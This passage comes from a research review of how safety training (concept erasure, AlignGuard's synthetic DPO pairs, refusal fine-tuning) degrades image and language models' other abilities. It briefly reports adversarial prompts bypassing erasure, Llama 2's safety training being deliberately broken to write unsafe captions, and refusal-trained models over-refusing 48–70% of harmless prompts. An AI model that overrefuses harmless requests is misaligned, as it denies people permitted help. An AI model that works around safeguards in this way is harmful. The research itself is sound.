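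ACE is the best counterexample, with 99.5% removal and no drop in its average on either GenEval or T2I-CompBench++. Its small gain on GenEval is within the range of chance. Its 2D position score fell by 31%, but gains in texture and shape offset this in the T2I-CompBench++ average. Yousaf and colleagues obtained higher base scores for texture and shape, and measured against those, ACE's average would be down by about 3%. That is a small loss for almost complete removal, but it comes from a single set of measurements.

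Damage can also be greatest on prompts close to the erased concept, and it barely shows up in general benchmarks. On unsafe prompts rewritten to be harmless, ACE scored 15% below the base model. ResAlign-s scored 41% below it, although it lost only 6% on T2I-CompBench++. A developer who erases nudity should therefore separately test how well the model generates harmless pictures of people.

The removal rates in the table make the gentler methods look safer than they are, because the 200 test prompts were not designed to get around the safety training. Yousaf and colleagues compared several of the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using adversarial prompts, which are designed to do that. These prompts still produced nudity 65% of the time with SPM and 24% with UCE, compared with 3% for SalUn and 1.4% for AdvUnlearn. Some of the damage done by the aggressive methods therefore came with better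 protection against determined users. The comparison did not include ACE or ResAlign, so it's unclear whether they would resist adversarial prompts.

Some of the damage is not forgetting. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) classifies SAFREE, one of the 16 methods, as intervening during image generation without changing the model's weights. With SAFREE, the model still lost 8% on T2I-CompBench++ and 31% on 2D position, though switching SAFREE off would restore everything. These losses suggest that suppressing a concept can disturb composition even without training, and the same effect may account for part of the loss in trained models.

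### How well a second comparison agrees

Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing methods on the same base model, so their results allow a cross-check. The base model scored 67.6% on their safety measure, which includes adversarial prompts.

| Method | Prompts that still produced nudity | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 59.8% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | −21.2% | −35.7% |
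| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | −20.4% | −35.0% |
| RECE | 18.1% | −2.0% | −7.6% |
| MACE | 7.4% | −18.0% | −40.5% |
| STEREO | 2.5% | −8.4% | −23.2% |
| DES | 1.0% | −6.2% | −6.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | −17.3% | −10.9% |

Safer models aren't necessarily more damaged, even when the test includes adversarial prompts. SafeCLIP lost a fifth of its TIFA score and still let through more than half of the original nudity. DES blocked almost all of it and lost 6% on TIFA. SAGE, the remedy proposed in the same paper, did nearly as well on safety (1.2%) and lost 1.2% on TIFA.

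The abilities that declined most also varied by method. AdvUnlearn lost 30% of its accuracy on TIFA's counting questions and 18% on food, while MACE lost 13% on counting and 35% on food. A ranking averaged over many methods, like the one from T2I-CompBench++, therefore poorly predicts which abilities a particular method will damage.

Three methods appear in both papers' T2I-CompBench++ results, and the losses are similar for two of them. AdvUnlearn lost 37% in one paper and 38% in the other, and RECE lost 5% and 7%. The papers also report similar GenEval losses for AdvUnlearn (10% and 11%) and similar success rates with two objects (19.9% and 20.5%).

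MACE is the exception, losing 16% on GenEval in the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues but 41% in those by Yousaf and colleagues. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because the loss in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests is still only 15% on the four tasks that both papers used. The gap isn't specific to GenEval either, since MACE lost 17% and 35%, respectively, on T2I-CompBench++. MACE's FID was also much worse in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, 24.87 against 18.82, although the base models had similar FIDs.

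The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested different versions of MACE. Yousaf and colleagues used publicly available checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) for the existing methods. Komaei Koma and colleagues say only that they implemented all methods on the same base model. Different training settings could have produced a version of MACE that does less damage, but neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this. If this explanation is right, the settings can matter as much as the choice of method, and a figure such as "MACE loses 16%" applies only to the checkpoint tested.

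### What is known about newer models

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which fails most two-object prompts even before safety training. Current image models follow prompts much better, and many use a transformer as the denoiser instead of the older U-Net, but structured tests of their safety-trained versions are hard to find. Even *eval-unlearn*, a software library from September 2026 that tests 12 methods using TIFA and other measures, targets Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mansi and colleagues list support for SDXL, a larger model from 2023, as future work.

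The only structured result beyond the 1.x models is for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Yousaf and colleagues found that AlignGuard lowered its TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, and that SAGE lowered it to 75.7. SAGE lowered the score by 3.4 points on this model but by only 0.9 on version 1.4, so a method that does little harm to one model may do more harm to another.

Researchers have mostly used the coarse measures for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX (a family of models from Black Forest Labs). *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measures Stable Diffusion 3's general ability by CLIPScore on 200 COCO captions. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) tests nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and uses CLIPScore, FID and two measures of how closely the new images resemble the original model's.

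The coarse results do show that newer models are not immune:

- On Stable Diffusion 3, Alam and colleagues found that UCE lowered CLIPScore by 2.5% and ESD by 3.1%.
- On the same model, *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that two existing methods lowered the match between images and prompts, while the paper's own method kept it high.
- On FLUX.1 [dev], a model with 12 billion parameters, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that the erasure method EraseAnything reduced CLIPScore from 0.235 to 0.223, or by 5.5%.

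On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DES lowered CLIPScore by 4% and TIFA by 6%, while STEREO lowered them by 7% and 8%. EraseAnything may therefore reduce FLUX's ability to follow prompts by a similar percentage. This is a rough guess, since nobody has shown that CLIPScore and TIFA are related in the same way for FLUX.

The ranking of methods may carry over between models better than the size of the losses. Alam and colleagues tested four methods on SDXL. UCE had the best CLIPScore, followed by SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, the same order as on T2I-CompBench++ with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four methods are too few to be sure, but the agreement suggests that methods that cause smaller losses on one model also do so on a larger one.

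A newer model can also lose its compositional ability in post-training, although the direct evidence comes from training on general preferences rather than safety. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) applied DPO to FLUX.1 [dev] at the default learning rate, and the GenEval and DPG-Bench scores collapsed. Adding the paper's safeguard at the same learning rate raised both scores above the base model's. A more modern architecture evidently doesn't prevent this damage, and the training procedure matters at least as much as it does for older models.

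Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's much-publicized failures in 2024 are weaker evidence of forgetting. The model often drew distorted human bodies, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) describes. Techzine reported online speculation that an overly strict filter for adult content was to blame. Stability AI never confirmed this, and its *License Update* attributes the problems mainly to body poses and words that were too rare in the training set. Even if filtering made some poses rarer, the model would have failed to learn them rather than forgotten them during safety post-training.

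Better tests of current models would need harder prompts. A model that gets nearly every two-object prompt right can lose some ability before its GenEval score falls, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 can with single objects. The damage might then appear only in prompts with five or six objects, each with its own colour and position.

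## How synthetic safe data is made and how it does damage

Many erasure methods teach a model what not to draw without showing it what to draw instead. Another approach trains the model on harmful prompts paired with harmless pictures. No large natural collection of such pairs exists, so developers use other models to make them. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process for image models. Some later papers still call the method SafetyDPO, its original name.

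### From 723 concepts to 23,690 pairs

The pipeline starts from a list of 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and sexual content, and has three steps:

1. A language model writes captions of at most 15 words for each concept. The instructions tell it to include the exact word and to choose a harmful meaning if the word also has a harmless one.
2. A language model rewrites each caption to remove the harmful content.
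3. The image model that is about to receive the safety training draws a picture for each of the two captions.

For the concept "fight", for example, the unsafe caption might be "two men in red jackets fighting outside a bakery" and the safe one "two men in red jackets sharing bread outside a bakery". (This example is invented and milder than most real ones.) The image model generates a picture from each caption, and training then treats the safe picture as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected.

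The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, or about 33 per concept. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 for training and kept 8,000 for testing. They trained a separate LoRA, a small add-on to the frozen weights, for each of the seven categories and then merged the seven into one.

The two captions in a pair are supposed to differ as little as possible, but the rewriting instructions also allow a caption with the opposite meaning, as long as it is very positive. Automatic detectors flagged only 43% of the images made from CoProV2's unsafe prompts, and the pipeline does not discard the rest. The detectors surely miss some harmful images, but many of the images that the model learns to avoid are probably harmless.

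### The loss and its two terms

AlignGuard trains on these pairs with a version of DPO adapted to diffusion models. DPO uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Diffusion models don't provide this probability for an image, so the method uses the denoising error instead. A model that predicts the noise in a picture well is more likely to generate similar pictures. For an image $x$ and a prompt $p$, $e_\theta(x,p)$ denotes the squared error from the pretraining loss.

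Let $x^+$ be the preferred image and $x^-$ the rejected one. A frozen copy of the base model, marked "ref", provides the starting point for measuring how much each error has changed:

$$d^+ = e_\theta(x^+,p) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^+,p), \qquad d^- = e_\theta(x^-,p) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^-,p)$$

The diffusion DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+,x^-,p) = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(d^+ - d^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls when the error on the preferred image falls relative to the error on the rejected one.

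AlignGuard adds up two such losses. With $U$ for unsafe and $S$ for safe, they are

$$L_{\text{align}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U), \qquad L_{\text{con}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

The first term, $L_{\text{align}}$, makes the model safer. Given the prompt about fighting, it favours the picture of the men sharing bread, so it rewards the model for not following its prompt, whereas pretraining rewarded the model for following it. Ideally the model would learn to ignore only the word "fighting", but if the preferred picture also contains errors, such as a third man or blue jackets, the loss rewards those too.

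Counting errors must be common in the preferred images, because the base model generates those images itself and early Stable Diffusion models often produce the wrong number of objects. The model was already making these mistakes, though, so training on them probably reinforces old errors more than it creates new ones.

Liu and colleagues recognized that the first term could damage the model's general abilities, and added $L_{\text{con}}$ to prevent this. $L_{\text{con}}$ uses the same two pictures but pairs them with the safe prompt, so the preferred picture is also the one that fits the prompt. But this term directly covers only scenes like those in the rewritten captions. If the captions rarely mention vases or yellow beaks, for example, little in the training protects the model's ability to draw them.

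### How the loss can fall while the preferred image gets worse

The DPO loss depends only on the difference $d^+ - d^-$, where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the changes in the model's error on the preferred and rejected images. If training raises the error on the preferred image by 0.01 and the error on the rejected image by 0.03, the difference is −0.02. The loss falls even though the model has become worse at both images.

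With an illustrative $\beta=100$, the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because both changes are zero. The damaging update reduces it to about 0.13. An update that lowered the preferred image's error by 0.01 and left the rejected image's error unchanged would reduce it only to about 0.31. The loss is therefore lower for the update that raised the error on both images than for the one that did no harm.

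*Diffusion-SDPO* measured this effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on ordinary human preferences about images. During training, the gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. In a longer run, scores from models that predict human preferences rose at first, then levelled off or declined, and the pictures developed oversaturated colours and artificial textures.

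The gradients explain how this happens. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. Training moves the weights so as to lower the first error and raise the second. Apart from a positive factor that scales both gradients equally, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is close to zero and the preferred image's error falls. If they point in similar directions and $g^-$ is longer, the error rises. The gradient of a squared error also tends to grow with the error, so the rejected image's influence can increase as training raises its error. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the objective pushes in all directions alike and can move the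 model away from the region where realistic images lie.

This may be a particular problem for closely matched pairs. *Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that when a video diffusion model trained with DPO barely distinguishes between two samples, the updates for them are nearly identical, so lowering the likelihood of the rejected sample also lowers that of the preferred one. Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement in language models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that also attribute it to pairs of similar answers, and cites several papers in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning.

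AlignGuard pairs each unsafe picture with a similar safe one so that training focuses on what makes the first unsafe. This is sensible because a poorly matched pair also teaches the model to ignore harmless parts of the prompt. But if Xu and colleagues are right, a very close match makes it harder to suppress the unsafe picture without also suppressing the safe one.

Nobody seems to have measured these errors in safety training, so it's uncertain how much of AlignGuard's damage arises this way. A higher denoising error doesn't always mean worse pictures. In the *Diffusion-SDPO* tests, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with standard diffusion DPO still beat the base model on all five automatic measures, including CLIPScore (0.355 against 0.348). The risk of damage depends on the settings and the length of training.

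### What the model should draw instead

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, and the closest equivalent for an image model would be to produce a blank picture or a warning. Liu and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. To measure safety, they generated images from CoProV2's unsafe test prompts and calculated the share that detectors flagged. They measured image quality on 3,000 COCO captions.

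| Preferred image for the unsafe prompt | Flagged as harmful | FID | CLIPScore × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign on top | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Paired safe image, without $L_{\text{con}}$ | 16% | 74.8 | 30.8 |
| Paired safe image, with $L_{\text{con}}$ | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

(The FID values are all high, probably because the sample is small.)

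The black image was the worst target on both safety and FID. It has nothing in common with what the model would otherwise generate, so the first term conflicts with every word of the prompt, including the harmless ones. Paired safe images conflict with much less of the prompt, and they produced the safest model.

The warning sign did the least damage to quality, which fits the same explanation, because most of the preferred picture is still what the prompt asked for. Keeping most of the requested picture also helps explain why the resulting model was less safe, since even a model that learned this target perfectly would draw part of the harmful scene under the sign.

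Leaving out $L_{\text{con}}$ worsened all three measures. FID rose from 71.0 to 74.8, CLIPScore fell from 32.3 to 30.8, and the share of flagged images more than doubled. Liu and colleagues write that FID fell and CLIPScore rose, but their table shows the opposite. Their sentence is probably a slip, since the table fits their conclusion that the term protects quality.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the merging step also affects the scores. The method chooses which parts of the seven LoRAs to keep by running a sample of unsafe prompts through each of them. With 100 sample prompts, the merged model's CLIPScore was 32.3. With 10 or 50, it was about 33.3, almost the same as the base model's, and the share of flagged images rose only from 7% to 8%. Most of AlignGuard's published CLIPScore loss on this model seems to come from the merging rather than the data. The gap between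 the warning sign and the paired safe image is smaller than this variation, but the damage from black images and from omitting $L_{\text{con}}$ is larger.

The experiment on the amount of data is weak evidence that a small synthetic dataset causes more forgetting. Training on half of CoProV2 gave a CLIPScore of 27.2, five points lower than training on all of it, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from large datasets. But training on 10% or 25% gave 27.3, and FID stayed between 71.9 and 72.9 in all three smaller runs. Safety didn't improve steadily with more data either, as detectors flagged 10% of images after training on a tenth of the data and 17% after training on half. Because the five-point jump appears only with the full dataset, it looks more like a change in measurement than an effect of dataset size. Liu and colleagues may have scored the smaller runs with a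 different version of CLIP, since published CLIPScores for nearly identical base models differ by that much.

### What AlignGuard costs

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three base models, with similar gains in safety:

| Model | Flagged as harmful | FID | CLIPScore × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 69.8 → 71.0 | 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 70.5 → 72.0 | 35.0 → 34.1 |
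| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 68.9 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 34.7 |

FID worsened by 6.3 points on SDXL, about five times as much as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although SDXL's CLIPScore fell slightly less. A change in style could explain this. *SPOT* (2026), which proposes a competing method, shows AlignGuard's images for some COCO captions. The images mostly kept the requested content, but several had a simpler style, particularly with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Liu and colleagues also scored how much a model's images differ from one another. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL and didn't change on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

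AlignGuard is supposed to remove only the harmful part of the scene when given an unsafe prompt. Liu and colleagues show examples that kept the pose and layout, but *SPOT* shows a violent prompt producing pictures of notebooks and a self-harm prompt producing crude cartoons. Both papers chose their own examples, so they don't show how often either result occurs. We would expect images like the notebooks if the model had learned to ignore the whole prompt rather than just its harmful part.

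Liu and colleagues report only FID and CLIPScore as quality measures, apart from the test of variety, so they could have missed damage to composition. The best structured evidence is still the 4% drop in TIFA that Yousaf and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where CLIPScore fell by 2.5%. No comparable result exists for SDXL, where FID worsened most.

Making the safe pictures may still be worthwhile when there are many concepts to remove. Liu and colleagues also tried to erase all 723 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two existing methods. ESD raised FID to 117 and UCE to 245, compared with 71 for AlignGuard. After UCE, detectors flagged only 2% of images, but a CLIPScore of 3.1 suggests that the pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

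### Three questions about synthetic data

*SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes catastrophic forgetting to "synthetic data" generated offline, and criticizes AlignGuard for relying on fixed pairs. "Synthetic" is too broad to explain the damage, so it's more useful to ask who made the data, whether developers refresh it during training, and whether the target contradicts the prompt.

Safe-CLIP, which appeared as SafeCLIP in the earlier comparison, shows why the first question matters. It retrains CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, built its training set in the opposite direction from AlignGuard's. They started with safe captions and photographs from COCO, which people had written and taken, and generated an unsafe counterpart for each:

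1. They collected 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, some written by hand and some by a language model, and used them to fine-tune Llama 2. This small set was enough to break Llama 2's own safety training and turn it into a writer of unsafe captions.
2. They had the model write two unsafe versions of each safe caption, ranked them by how unsafe they were and how close they stayed to the original, and trained the model further on these rankings with DPO.
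3. The finished writer added a randomly chosen kind of harm to each COCO caption, and a separate diffusion model, trained on explicit material, drew the result.

The ViSU dataset contains 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, a safe photograph, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. Twenty people checked 1,000 of these sets. They judged that 89.6% of the captions and 73.2% of the images labeled unsafe were in fact unsafe, and that the safe and unsafe captions matched in meaning 82.8% of the time.

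The unsafe half of ViSU is synthetic, while people wrote the safe text. In AlignGuard, a language model generated both the safe and unsafe captions, and the base model generated both images. Safe-CLIP's captions come from outside the model, but the original encoder produces the target vectors for unsafe captions, so Safe-CLIP still trains partly on the original model's output.

The three methods differ as follows:

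| Method | Who made the training data? | Refreshed during training? | Does the target contradict the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Language model (captions), base model (images) | No | For unsafe prompts |
| Safe-CLIP | People (safe half), other models (unsafe half) | No | For unsafe captions |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1* | Mostly other models (prompts), the model in training (images) | Yes | Partly, for unsafe prompts |

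The last column is nearly the same for all three because any model that answers a harmful prompt with a harmless picture disregards part of the prompt. A developer can only reduce this contradiction or balance it with prompts that the model should follow exactly.

Choosing a better target doesn't always help much. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues blame Safe-CLIP's lost performance on forcing each unsafe concept towards a single predetermined safe target, so their method takes into account how close the target is to the unsafe concept. But in the TIFA comparison, the two methods did almost equally badly. Either the choice of target wasn't the main problem, or the new targets weren't much better for generating images.

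Training data generated by the model itself can also become outdated if it isn't refreshed as the model changes. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO assumes its pairs resemble what the model currently generates, and that training on outside collections breaks this assumption. AlignGuard's images come from the model it starts with, but they stay fixed during training. Its seven LoRAs had on average about 2,200 training pairs each and went through them at least seven times, while the model moved further from the one that generated the images.

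The preferred picture also came from a different prompt. Before training, the model would rarely have drawn two men sharing bread when asked for a fight. So even though the model made AlignGuard's target for the first term, that target is unlike what the model would usually draw for the fight prompt from the start.

One experiment in *SafeDiffusion-R1* comes close to isolating the effect of refreshing the training images. The run used more than 30,000 prompts from AlignGuard's dataset, but the model generated new images throughout training, and these were scored with a reward. This run appears to be the one with a GenEval score of 48.8, compared with 42.1 for the base model. If so, prompts written by a language model don't inevitably damage composition. But the improvement can't be credited to fresh images alone, because the training algorithm and the target also changed, and the paper doesn't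 report a GenEval score for AlignGuard.

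## Why data unlike the model's own outputs causes more forgetting

AlignGuard's preferred pictures differ from what the model would usually draw for an unsafe prompt, and several research groups suspect that this kind of mismatch causes much of the safety tax. They hypothesize that a model loses more of its other abilities when the safety data differ more from its own outputs. If so, a developer could reduce the damage just by changing the source of the refusals.

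The hypothesis fits AlignGuard's poor results with black images, but most direct tests of it use language models. A language model assigns an explicit probability to each answer, so researchers can calculate how much training has changed those probabilities.

### A worked example

The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible answers $y$ to a prompt, it is

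$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if $p$ often produces answers that are very unlikely under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result.

Suppose a model responds to a harmful question with an unsafe answer with probability 0.5, a safe answer in its own style with probability 0.4, and a safe answer in a foreign style with probability 0.1. A developer could make it safe in two ways:

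- Train it only on the foreign-style answer. If the model learns this perfectly, that answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 1, and $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \log(1/0.1) = 2.30$.
- Sample the model's own answers, discard the unsafe ones and train on the rest. Both safe probabilities double, to 0.8 and 0.2, and $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \log 2 = 0.69$.

Both models are now perfectly safe on this question, but the first has moved more than three times as far. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove that no perfectly safe model can do better than the second. If $\alpha$ is the share of the base model's answers that are safe, then any perfectly safe distribution $r$ satisfies

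$$\text{KL}(r\,\|\,\text{base}) = -\log\alpha + \text{KL}(r\,\|\,\text{base}_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\text{base}_{\text{safe}}$ is the base model with its unsafe answers removed. The first term is the unavoidable cost of becoming safe (0.69 in the example). The second is the extra cost of a foreign style (1.61).

The reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, would be infinite for both models because the unsafe answer now has probability zero. In real training, the probability never quite reaches zero. If each answer missing from the training data kept a probability of 1%, the divergence would be about 3.2 for the foreign style and 1.6 for the model's own answers, so the order is the same.

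The KL divergence in this example is measured on answers to a harmful question, whereas the safety tax appears on harmless ones, so the example doesn't show that the first model would be worse at mathematics. The divergence and the tax may be connected because all answers depend on the same weights, but only experiments can show how closely.

### Short refusals and long ones

In their refusal experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on data very unlike a reasoning model's usual output. Each of the 1,000 examples in the DirectRefusal dataset has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. They also trained the same model on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset whose refusals come after several paragraphs of reasoning about the request.

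| % | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average accuracy | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

Accuracy fell by 7 points with the longer refusals instead of 31, but nearly a third of the answers were still harmful. The two models differed so much in safety that the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy fell less because the refusals were longer or because the model learned less from them.

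Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model as s1.1. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of s1.1 by 7 points and that of LIMO by 8, but it lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by only 1. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues conjecture that data from a model's own family do less damage.

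GPQA has only 198 questions, so these losses amount to 14, 16 and 2 questions. The DeepSeek model may have lost little accuracy because the training had little effect on it, since its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO is a counterexample, because it lost 8 points without becoming any safer.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside safety training. After SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters forgot much more broadly than a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not, so model family was not the only difference between them.

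### Letting the model rewrite the safety data

A more direct test is to keep the content of the safety data and change the wording. Xie, Huang and colleagues do this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. (Tiansheng Huang, the lead author of *Safety Tax*, is a co-author.) Distribution-grounded refinement, or DGR, has three steps:

1. The model that is about to receive the safety training rewrites each example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer.
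2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens and those that comment on the task, for example by mentioning "rephrasing". The original text takes their place.
3. The model trains on the result with ordinary SFT.

Xie and colleagues tested this with three safety datasets on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same reasoning model. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

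| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting reduced the accuracy loss from 39 points to 9 and barely affected safety. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same effect, with accuracy falling from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data but only to 60.1% with the rewritten data. These comparisons are more informative than comparing DirectRefusal with SafeChain because the models are almost equally safe. But the smaller model still lost between 9 and 16 points with rewritten data, so using the model's own words doesn't remove the safety tax under these training settings.

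Xie and colleagues also argue that the loss grows with "distribution shift". They had the model solve the MATH500 problems before and after safety training and measured how similar the two sets of solutions were. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, similarity declined and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

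The two results for 600 original examples should be about the same, but they are 16.4% and 29.0%, so the accuracy of any single run is uncertain by perhaps ten points or more. The gain from rewriting is much larger than that. The correlation with similarity is weaker evidence, because a model that starts refusing mathematics problems, or solving them wrongly, will produce dissimilar text for that reason alone. The similarity scores don't measure the distance between the training data and the original model, which is what the hypothesis is about.

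Models need very little data to learn to refuse. After training on only ten examples, the model gave safe answers to 88% to 98% of harmful prompts, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already knew which requests were harmful and that safety training mainly activates this knowledge. But the models trained on ten examples also refused 48% to 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, while the original model refused none.

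Most of the safety gain from DirectRefusal came within the first ten examples, but reasoning accuracy continued to fall steeply between 100 and 600 examples. Most of the later examples therefore seem to have reduced accuracy without adding much safety, although the paper doesn't give reasoning scores for the ten-example models.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Two more general studies compare KL divergence with forgetting directly. Neither involved safety training, but they cover many more training runs.

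In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used SFT for some runs, with answers from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o for the first two tasks, and GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, for others. They varied the training settings over dozens of runs and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained with GRPO had forgotten less.

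The best predictor of forgetting was $\text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2=0.71$).

Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version so they could run many more tests, using a small network that had learned to label clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, the network only had to get odd and even right, so any even label was correct for a 4. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. In some runs they trained it to imitate an arbitrary correct labelling, such as calling every even digit 0. In others they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct label. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, all runs fell close to a single curve, and KL divergence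 explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

They then calculated the labels that would solve the task perfectly while changing the network as little as possible. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate test, a network trained by SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network forgot no more than that network had. This is strong evidence that, at least in the toy version, the choice of target affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does. A safety developer also chooses among many acceptable targets, since a model can refuse a harmful request in many ways.

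The mathematical argument in *RL's Razor* uses the KL divergence in the other direction. Under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever perfect solution has the lowest $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, the quantity in the worked example. The direction made little difference in the toy experiment, where $\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$ explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%, which is a reason for caution about remedies that restrict the weight update, such as gradient projection.

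Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on further mathematics problems and on two safety benchmarks. They compared SFT on the model's own correct answers from before training, SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO.

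The table shows the average loss on the other tasks in percentage points, followed by $\text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ in brackets, for the two smaller models.

| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
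| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Across these 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line explains only 27% of the variation. This is partly because the calculation pools three tasks with very different KL values. Training on Countdown produced many times more KL divergence than training on MMLU but caused similar losses. Among the six IFEval runs, higher KL divergence always came with a larger loss.

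Other cases contradict the hypothesis more directly. On MMLU, both models forgot slightly more after training on their own answers than on the larger model's answers, although their KL divergence was lower. In four of the six rows, training on the model's own answers lowered scores by at least 14 points, so using data the model wrote isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting, which suggests that the original answers had become outdated.

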